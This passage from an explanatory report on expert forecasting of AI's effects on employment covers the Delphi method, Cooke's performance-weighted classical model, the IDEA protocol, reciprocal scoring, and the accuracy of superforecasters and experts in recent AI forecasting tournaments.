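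Gordon and Helmer showed the spread of answers for office automation as a bar on a chart without printing the years, but they gave a rule for the typical item. If the median is *x* years away, the interquartile range runs on average from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For office automation, with a median 11 years away, that would be about 1971 to 1982. Panelists also gave the year by which they were 90% sure the event would have happened, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median. For office automation that would be about 1984, or 20 years away.

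According to the BLS, the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 86 million in 1975. The number of clerical workers, the people one would most expect office machines to replace, rose from under 11 million to about 15 million. Unemployment was high in 1975, at 8.5%, because of a deep recession.

These figures don't settle the question, because the panel forecast displacement and the figures measure net employment. Machines did take over much of the work of telephone operators and bookkeepers, and many of those workers may have moved to other jobs. It is also unclear whether the panel meant a quarter of the whole US workforce or a quarter of office and service workers. A quarter of the whole workforce would have meant about 17 million people losing their jobs to automation in offices and services, well over the number of clerical workers in 1964. A quarter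 of office and service workers is less far-fetched, but as with the Pew–Elon question, there is no official statistic to check it against. In either case, the wave of unemployment that worried the panel did not arrive.

Almost all the panelists thought that unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected it to bring social upheaval. The rest thought that governments would take measures in time. The panel rated ten of these measures for how effective, desirable and likely they were, and the table shows four of them.

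| Measure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating new types of employment | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
| Retraining people who lose jobs to automation | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Shortening the work week by 20% | Minor to moderate | Neutral to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Protecting household and service jobs by law | None to minor | Negative | Minor |

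The three ratings rose and fell together across all ten measures. This may be because good policies are more likely to pass, or because panelists expected what they hoped for. Four rounds of questionnaires do not correct a bias that the whole panel shares.

Some respondents did not share the general alarm. One wrote that there is "no relation between level of technology and level of employment", and that technology was changing no faster than it had for a century. This is close to what the low-displacement camp argues today, and it describes the following decades better than the panel's forecast. Gordon and Helmer printed the remark anonymously in an appendix. They admitted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let the panels criticize those reasons, even if that took another round.

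### What made the answers converge

Gordon and Helmer measured convergence by dividing the final interquartile range by the original one for each question they repeated. The median ratio was five-eighths. Of the four panels they compared, three had ratios of 0.60 to 0.63, while the automation panel converged least, with a ratio of 0.73.

Part of the convergence may have come from changes in the panel. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in the first round, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Judging by the participation figures, 26 people took part at some point, of whom four answered all four rounds and 11 answered only one. Most of the people behind the final forecast therefore had no first-round opinion to revise. Gordon and Helmer thought that so many substitutions had probably made convergence harder, but the substitutions also make it impossible to tell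 from the totals who changed their minds.

The organizers also dropped questions after the first round when the answers were far apart and the subject seemed unimportant. They acknowledged that nobody knows whether those answers would have converged. The five-eighths therefore applies only to questions they chose to pursue.

Clearer wording can bring panelists' answers closer together even when they have learned nothing about the future. In an early version of one question, Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. They replaced this with a question about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and in the last round they explained that comprehending meant being able to respond to printed questions.

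| Round | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1995 | 1985–2025 |
| Fourth | 1990 | 1984–2000 |

The range shrank from 40 years to 16. Some of that was surely due to the explanation, which removed a misunderstanding, and some to the feedback. But no machine could do this by 2000, and programs that can read and answer such a wide variety of questions arrived only with the language models of the 2020s. The panel's answers had converged while moving further from the truth, so the final range would have misled a reader more than the third round's.

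### Do the rounds make forecasts more accurate?

Separating learning from conformity requires questions with known answers and a group that answers twice without seeing any feedback. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes such an experiment, which RAND ran in 1964. Staff members answered 20 almanac-type questions. One group filled in four questionnaires with feedback between them, and a control group filled in two without feedback.

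Brown measures error on each question as the absolute value of ln(*x*/*T*), where *x* is the group's median and *T* is the true answer. A median of twice the true figure and a median of half of it both score 0.69. Summed over all the questions, the Delphi group's errors were no smaller than those the control group had made by its second round. The Delphi group's answers agreed more closely, but the control group's also converged, so people apparently move somewhat closer together just by thinking again.

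Convergence in a Delphi panel is easy to mistake for success. In RAND's first Delphi study, in the early 1950s, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest in the first round, but only about three times the smallest after five rounds. Nobody could check the answer, and the experts still chose quite different industries as targets, with only steel on every list. Their estimates had converged, but they hadn't agreed on the reasoning behind them. The same could easily happen with unemployment forecasts, where two people can both say 7% and have incompatible ideas of what AI will do.

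Other evidence is more favorable to Delphi. Brown reports an experiment by Robert Campbell, who had students in two graduate seminars forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. Half used Delphi questionnaires, and the other half talked freely and used the usual methods of business forecasting. The Delphi groups were more accurate. In later RAND experiments led by Norman Dalkey, anonymous feedback improved the group's estimate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make it worse.

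In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi groups beat the plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won five times, lost once and tied twice. This is reasonable evidence that the method helps a little, and the best argument for using it, but a count of wins doesn't show how large the gains were. Many of the experiments also used students and almanac questions. Somebody in the group may know part of the answer to an almanac question, and feedback can spread it, but no one on a panel today knows the unemployment rate in 2030.

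Delphi's harshest critic, Harold Sackman, worked at RAND, where the method was developed. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that their agreement was often "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He cited considerable evidence that the answers of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable, and recommended that governments and companies drop the conventional method until someone had validated it by experiment. Sackman compared Delphi with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, not with other forecasting methods, so his criticism doesn't show that a committee or a single adviser would do better. He also wrote that the unreliability of most Delphi results was suggested, not proven.

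Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test because so few people go back to them. In a brief RAND review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) found that many of the 1964 forecasts had come true, including artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. Bauman also counts the elimination of some jobs by robots. That is a much weaker claim than the displacement of a quarter of the workforce, and almost any forecast of automation would meet it.

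The clearest miss Bauman identifies is population. The panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. The experts had deliberately departed from the historical trend. Gordon and Helmer noted that the panel's whole interquartile range lay below a simple extrapolation of past growth, mostly because its members expected birth control to slow growth.

The space panel shows that experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Its forecasts for the next 15 years were remarkably close together, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. Their summary of the forecasts for 1984 included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, none of which has happened. Three years later, in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), Helmer still thought it "virtually certain" that there would be a permanent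 Moon colony by 2000. The specialists all relied on the same plans, so they were all wrong when governments changed those plans. A panel drawn mostly from AI companies could make the same mistake by relying on the industry's own expectations.

*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a more systematic check, in which researchers went back to the people who had contributed to a Delphi forecast in 1969. The forecasts had proved too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project. Like the 1964 examples, this suggests that panels tend to expect change too soon, but one study can't give a general rate of error.

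### Later panels and the future of work

Delphi is still popular for questions about work. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked nearly 300 experts how work and technology would change by 2050. It used an online form of Delphi without separate rounds, in which people can return at any time, see the others' current answers and change their own. On average, the experts expected world unemployment to reach about 24% by 2050, roughly four times its level when they answered.

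Like any average, the 24% figure could hide a split between two camps. The Millennium Project later wrote three contrasting scenarios for 2050, which are more useful for planning. The 24% forecast was made years before ChatGPT and can't be checked against the outcome for decades, but it already looks like one from the high-displacement camp.

### When the panel stays split

Panels do not always converge. Helmer reported that in a few cases the answers gathered around two different values, as if two schools of thought had formed. He suspected that the two sides were using different data or interpreting the same data differently. He thought the panel might find the cause and remove it in further rounds, and that even if it did not, it would have clarified the reasons on each side.

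This is the likeliest outcome for a panel on AI and jobs that includes both camps, but the usual Delphi summary could hide it. Suppose ten people forecast US unemployment in 2030:

4%, 4.5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5.5%, 6%, 7%, 14%, 16%

The median is 5.25% and the interquartile range is 5% to 7%. The organizers would normally send back only these figures, which don't show that two people expect a disaster. Any minority smaller than a quarter of the panel falls outside the range if its forecasts are all at the same end.

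Now suppose the person who said 14% sees the summary, doubts herself and lowers her answer to 8%, while the person who said 7% moves to 6%. The median is still 5.25%, but the range has narrowed by half, to between 5% and 6%. The share of the panel expecting unemployment above 10% has dropped from two in ten to one in ten. With probability averaging, the combined chance of that outcome would also roughly halve, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

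Organizers can address conformity by showing the panel every answer instead of the median and range, and by publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones. Brown also mentions asking people who revise an estimate to explain why. This is the simplest way to detect conformity, since people who merely gave way usually can't name a new argument that persuaded them. For jobs, it would help to ask for probabilities as well, so that a panelist who lowers her best guess for unemployment from 14% to 8% can still report a one in three chance that it will exceed 10%.

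### Discussion without consensus

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant from Australia, drops consensus as a goal and doesn't require experts to justify answers far from the median. The experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers without names and discuss them, while a facilitator encourages them to compare evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question. Afterward they answer privately again, and the organizers combine the answers with a formula.

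For a quantity such as the unemployment rate, the protocol asks for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and the expert's confidence that the true value will lie between the first two. Suppose someone answers 4%, 12% and 6%, with 80% confidence. To make the answers comparable, the organizers can stretch everyone's range to the same level, say 90%:

- lower limit: 6 − (6 − 4) × 90/80 = 3.75%
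- upper limit: 6 + (12 − 6) × 90/80 = 12.75%

Delphi panels commonly finish by averaging the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. This is quantile averaging, so a panel on AI and jobs that is split into two camps should average the experts' probabilities at the last step instead.

The best evidence on how much discussion changes people's minds comes from a 2024 study of a related dispute by the Forecasting Research Institute. An earlier tournament on existential risk had left the views of different groups far apart, so the researchers recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

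The participants had more time and closer contact than an ordinary Delphi panel allows, but neither group moved much toward the other. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The two groups agreed much more about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, which the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

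Twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed, can't show how a typical panel would behave. But the result makes it unlikely that a few rounds of questionnaires would reconcile economists with the most alarmed people in the AI industry. If such a panel did converge quickly, conformity would be a more plausible explanation than persuasion. The group's agreement about the longer term may carry over to jobs, though. Some who expect little job loss by 2030 might accept that AI will eventually displace most workers, in which case they disagree with the other camp about timing.

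Jobs are also an easier subject than extinction in one respect, because new data arrive every month. A panel could ask each camp in advance how its forecast for 2030 would change if payroll records showed, by mid-2028, that experienced workers in the most exposed occupations were losing ground as the youngest workers have. Suppose a skeptic would then raise the chance of 10% unemployment from 2% to 20%, and an alarmed forecaster would cut it from 60% to 30% if experienced workers had not lost ground. Either result would bring their forecasts closer. If no such question would move either side, another round would add little, and the organizers can publish both forecasts with the reasons for each.

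## How does weighting experts by tested accuracy work?

When a Delphi panel stays split, its organizers have two sets of forecasts and no way to tell which deserves more weight. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method for choosing the weights. It tests the experts on questions with known answers and weights each expert's forecasts by the results. Public bodies have used this version of performance weighting, called the classical model, for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

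### From test answers to weights

The method has six steps:

1. The analysts write seed questions, usually ten or more, on the same subject as the real questions. They know the answers or soon will, but the experts do not.
2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and every real question. Some studies also ask for the 25th and 75th.
3. The analysts work out a calibration score, which measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should.
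4. They work out an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They choose a cut-off and give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below it.
6. The remaining experts get weights proportional to the calibration score times the information score. The combined forecast is a linear pool with these weights instead of equal ones.

Three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answer falls into them with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With ten seed questions, the expected counts are therefore 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula that compares the actual counts *O* with the expected counts *E*:

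*T* = 2 × [*O₁* ln(*O₁*/*E₁*) + *O₂* ln(*O₂*/*E₂*) + *O₃* ln(*O₃*/*E₃*) + *O₄* ln(*O₄*/*E₄*)]

An empty interval adds nothing. Suppose the true answers fall into expert A's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and into expert B's 4, 1, 1 and 4 times.

- A: 2 × [2 × 1 × ln(1/0.5) + 2 × 4 × ln(4/4.5)] = 0.89
- B: 2 × [2 × 4 × ln(4/0.5) + 2 × 1 × ln(1/4.5)] = 27.25

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *T*. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by luck. The table adds three more invented experts.

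| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| B | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 of 10 | 0.000005 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| D | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0, 0, 8, 2 | 2 of 10 | 0.002 |

A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require some intervals to contain half an answer. B is badly overconfident. C may have given very wide ranges to be safe, which lowers C's score only slightly. E's ranges miss the true answer no more often than A's, but E guessed too low on every question.

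The information score distinguishes precise experts from cautious ones. Suppose one seed question asks for a past unemployment rate, and the panel's percentiles and the true rate range from 3% to 8%. The analysts extend this span by a tenth of its width at each end, to 2.5–8.5%, and calculate the share *r* of the extended span that each of an expert's four intervals covers. The expert's score for the question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the intervals, where *p* is the probability assigned to each interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05).

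- A answers 3.5%, 4.5% and 6.5%, which gives 0.43.
- B answers 4.0%, 4.4% and 4.8%, which gives 1.51.

If the other nine questions give the same scores, A's product is 0.83 × 0.43 = 0.36 and B's is 0.000005 × 1.51 = 0.000008, so B gets about 0.002% of the weight. To match A, B would need an information score about 160,000 times as high as A's. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The scoring is designed this way so that precision can't make up for poor calibration.

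Some analysts try every possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions, which usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Others use a cut-off of 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight.

### Does it beat equal weights?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the others and used them to forecast the answer to the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

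Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and agreed with them, but argued that the test is biased. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who got it wrong and lowers the weight of those who got it right, and the combined forecast is then scored on that question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. If the experts are weighted by how well their forecasts fit the tosses, they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Without one of the tails, the first expert's forecast fits four times as well as the second's, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head instead gives that head a 32% chance.

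Cooke split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves, weighted the experts by their accuracy on each half, and tested those weights on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Later tests used many more splits. In its main test, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%. It repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions) and averaged the results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. The table also shows two tests by other researchers that Colson and Cooke review.

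| Test | Studies | Held-out questions | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | One at a time | In 9 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | Half | In 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | Every possible split | In 45 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | 20% | In 26 studies |
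| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 49 | 20% | In 42 studies |

The tests overlap because the 49 studies include the 33, and most of the favorable tests come from Cooke and his co-authors. Even so, favorable results in 42 of the 49 studies are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Clemen was right that the gain from performance weighting shrinks on held-out questions. Colson and Cooke scored the forecasts by the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights. On the questions used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecast scored on average 3.4 times as high as the equally weighted one. On held-out questions, it scored 1.4 times as high, or 1.6 times in the larger set of 49 studies.

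On held-out questions in the 49 studies, performance weighting did better overall than equal weighting because its ranges were much narrower. Its calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Narrow ranges are valuable to an engineer who needs a precise estimate, but less valuable to a state worried about a small chance of very high unemployment, because a wide range is more likely to include that outcome.

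*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes the early comparisons for measuring success with Cooke's own formula, which may have favored his method, and for reusing the questions that had set the weights. The later tests fixed only the second problem.

The gain appears smaller when measured by the distance between the combined forecast's median and the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the median of the performance-weighted pool. The pool's errors were therefore about 39% smaller, although Cooke and colleagues describe this as a 65% improvement. Most of the gain came from pooling, since the median of an equally weighted pool already had errors about 32% smaller than the average of medians. Performance weights reduced the remaining errors by only about 12%.

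Calleo simulated panels that contained both well-calibrated and flawed experts and measured accuracy with a standard score for percentile forecasts. When every expert kept some weight, performance weighting cut the error on new questions by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. With the best-scoring cut-off, results ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than equal weights. Including flawed experts by design favors any method that can find them, but the comparison between the cut-offs still suggests keeping every expert in the panel.

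### Are the differences between experts real?

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each seed question, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mix of different experts' answers. If experts differ only by luck, a real panel's scores should look like those of its scrambled versions.

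They did this 1,000 times for each study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. The differences between experts therefore seem real in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of panels may have none.

Most of the experts were poorly calibrated, and about three-quarters of the 530 had calibration scores below 0.05. Performance weighting helps most when a panel has at least one well-calibrated expert. On held-out questions, it beat equal weighting by a factor of 2.1 when the best expert scored above 0.5, and by a factor of 1.2 otherwise.

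Clemen had also asked whether the weights reward honest answers to each individual question. Cooke replied that rewarding honesty and finding accurate experts are different goals. He imagined two people who each give 1,000 daily forecasts of rain. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives a 5% to 45% chance of rain on 500 days that all stay dry, and a 55% to 95% chance on 500 days that are all wet. The second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, although Cooke calls this person "wildly inaccurate statistically". Many people would still rather hire the second forecaster, whose forecasts were above 50% on every wet day and below 50% on every dry one, because calibration is only part of what a planner wants from an expert.

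### Seed questions for AI and jobs

Good seed questions resemble the real ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator used past changes in food prices as seed questions and asked the experts to forecast future changes.

A panel on jobs could do the same with past changes in employment. Analysts could ask by what percentage the number of industrial truck operators changed between 2019 and 2024. An expert who thinks warehouses are automating quickly might answer −15%, 0% and 15%. The true figure, 28%, falls in the top interval. Such questions can cover five or ten years and still have a known answer today. But labor economists may remember the figures, and anyone can look them up, so the analysts would have to choose obscure occupations and supervise the answers. Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews or supervised group sessions and advise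 against sending out questionnaires.

Questions about the near future avoid the problem of remembered answers, but each kind has a weakness:

- **Next quarter's employment in an occupation.** Employment rarely changes much in three months, so most experts would give similar answers, and noise in the survey data could decide who scores well.
- **Adoption rates.** Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, part of a forecasting website, reports that 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. The figure depends on what people count, since some may think only of chatbots and overlook the AI in their other software.
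- **AI benchmark results.** These test what experts know about AI progress. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, disagreement about AI progress explained very little of the economists' disagreement about jobs.

The most useful seed questions would be those that the two camps answer differently, such as whether workers over 25 in the most exposed occupations will lose ground by mid-2027. If both camps expect unemployment between 4.1% and 4.6% next quarter, the result cannot show which camp is more accurate.

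A single surprise also tends to affect the answers to many seed questions about the labor market. A recession would raise unemployment and cut employment in most occupations at once. An expert who had not foreseen it could score 0.002, as E did, because of that single mistake, since the calibration score treats the ten errors as ten separate pieces of evidence. Calleo estimates that in three studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even thousands of them contain no more information than about 15 unrelated ones. Analysts can reduce the problem by drawing questions from different decades, countries and industries, and Calleo gives a correction for the score.

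### Does the skill carry over to 2035?

Even the favorable tests can't show whether experts who do better on seed questions also do better on the real ones. The answers to the real questions rarely come soon enough to check, so researchers set the weights using some seed questions and test them on others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the real questions if the differences between experts came from the circumstances of the test.

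Experts who are overconfident on seed questions are probably overconfident about the long term too. If someone's ranges for past employment missed the truth eight times out of ten, their narrow range for 2035 deserves little trust. But seed questions are much less likely to show who is right about whether AI will create enough new tasks. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to displace few workers until 2030 and very many afterward, while another expects it never to displace many. These two could give identical answers to every seed question that resolves by 2028. If they did, they would get equal weights, and the classical model would produce the same forecast as equal weighting.

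The weights also depend heavily on luck. Suppose a panel consists of A, C, D and E, who all expect unemployment of about 5%, and F, who expects about 15% and gives a 95% chance that it will exceed 10%. All five have the same information score. The true answers to the test questions fall 1, 4, 3 and 2 times into F's four intervals, for a calibration score of 0.31. F therefore gets about 17% of the weight, and the panel's probability of unemployment above 10% is about 17%. If one more true answer had fallen outside F's range, F's calibration score would be 0.10, like D's, and the panel's probability would drop to 6%. With equal weights, it would be 19%.

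Weights from real panels can be just as unstable. Cooke says that ten seed questions reveal only large differences between experts. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

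On social science panels, weighting can also give nearly all the influence to one expert. In the political violence study that Calleo analyzed, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, and the best-scoring cut-off gave one of them 98% of the weight. A panel on AI and jobs could easily have the same problem. Its organizer would do better to keep every expert in, publish the equal-weight forecast next to the weighted one, and treat a large gap between them as a reason for caution.

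### The nearest uses so far

No one appears to have used Cooke's model to forecast AI's effect on employment. The closest economic case is a survey on long-run economic growth that Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, ran in 2019 and 2020. Its ten experts included Daron Acemoglu, Charles Jones, Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, so several economists prominent in the debate about AI have already taken this kind of test. The institute ran the survey to improve estimates of the damage done by carbon emissions, which depends on how rich future generations will be. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Kingdon and colleagues, 2021) covers the wider project, including its long-term GDP projections.

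Cooke's 2022 list of studies includes one called "GDP2300", apparently the same survey, with nine experts and 11 seed questions. Performance weights raised the combined forecast's calibration score from 0.37 to 0.71 and its information score from 0.27 to 0.67. Those scores come from the same questions used to set the weights, so they probably overstate the gain. Still, the survey shows that leading economists will take such a test and that analysts can find suitable questions for them.

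Researchers who study AI risk have adopted parts of the approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the extra harm that language models could help people do. It uses the IDEA protocol, adding superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning and simple calibration exercises for people unused to estimating probabilities. Those exercises could also supply scores for weighting if there were enough of them and they resembled the real questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking experts' estimates against known outcomes as a key unsolved problem. Even finding a panel is hard, because few people know both AI and the fields where it might do harm. For forecasts about jobs, analysts would need people who know both AI and labor markets, and Karger and colleagues' experience suggests that many would decline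 to take part.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses Cooke's weights to combine the answers of several language models. It reports that they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though not the best result on every measure. More seed questions made the weights for each subject more stable, but a panel of economists, unlike language models, can't answer hundreds of them without tiring.

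### When no answer will come for years

Some methods score people on long-range questions without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, the organizers divide people into groups that cannot communicate and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to try to work out the truth, since its members are doing the same.

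Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict another group's median, breaks down when a forecaster thinks most others are wrong. Suppose the other group's median forecast for unemployment in 2035 is 5.2%, and the penalty is the squared distance from that median. A forecaster who believes the rate will be 15% and submits that number gets a penalty of 96, while one who submits 5% gets 0.04. Anyone who expects mass unemployment but knows that few others do therefore has an incentive to hide that belief. Delphi panels also suffer from this conformity, but reciprocal scoring explicitly rewards it. The existential risk tournament that preceded the 2024 adversarial collaboration used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. The groups still ended far apart, with a median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

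Predictions of other people's answers are more useful as a supplement. Organizers can ask both the skeptics and the alarmed forecasters to predict their own camp's median and the other camp's. Forecasters who can't say roughly what the other camp believes probably haven't understood its argument.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec of MIT and two colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to identify cases where the minority is right. Each person answers a question and estimates how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. Harrisburg is therefore more popular than predicted, even if most people say Philadelphia.

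Suppose a panel is asked whether US unemployment will exceed 10% by 2035, and 30% say yes. Those who say yes expect 35% of the panel to say yes, while those who say no expect only 10% to. The average prediction is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.5%. Because the actual share, 30%, is higher, "yes" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it.

But the method works because some people already know the answer, and nobody knows the unemployment rate in 2035. The people who say yes may be better informed, or they may only be aware that their opinion is unusual. Publicity can also change the result without changing anyone's forecast. If headlines about mass job losses led the panel to expect 40% to say yes, the same 30% would be fewer than predicted and "no" would win. Even when it works, the method only picks one of the two answers. It doesn't give the probability a state would need to decide whether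 the $1 million credit line is worth buying.

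## Whose forecasts about AI have been most accurate so far?

A panel could give more weight to people who have already forecast AI well, instead of writing its own test questions. Superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and staff, economists and the public all have some record by now. Views on jobs differ partly by group, since company leaders are among the most alarmed and economists mostly are not. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters and the public by the most. But very few of the forecasts that can be scored so far are about jobs.

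### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. At the end, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

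Four of the questions asked how well AI would do on particular tests. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results and gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

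| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but the experts had given each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios makes the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That greatly overstates the evidence, because all four outcomes followed from the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, and anyone who foresaw it would have done well on every question.

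On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and they were closer to the truth only on AI.

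Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at the 3rd percentile of participants.

The median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Even the median did only slightly better than the no-change rule and did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. Unemployment also moves slowly in most years, so a forecaster can look skilled for a long time by predicting no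 change.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), planned to run for three years. Each month, 339 experts answer a survey and explain their reasons (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The early surveys, or waves, covered general AI progress, science and adoption. Later ones covered AI research, security, robotics and the economy, and the ninth, in May and June 2026, covered major risks.

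The economists on this panel are not noticeably more skeptical of AI than the industry staff. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of expert groups on each suitable question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the industry members work at the five leading companies, so the results cannot show whether those companies' chief executives would answer like everyone else.

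Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions do not resolve against outside data. One asks what share of panelists will say in 2030 that AI progress has been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the Institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected this after readers pointed out the mistake, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

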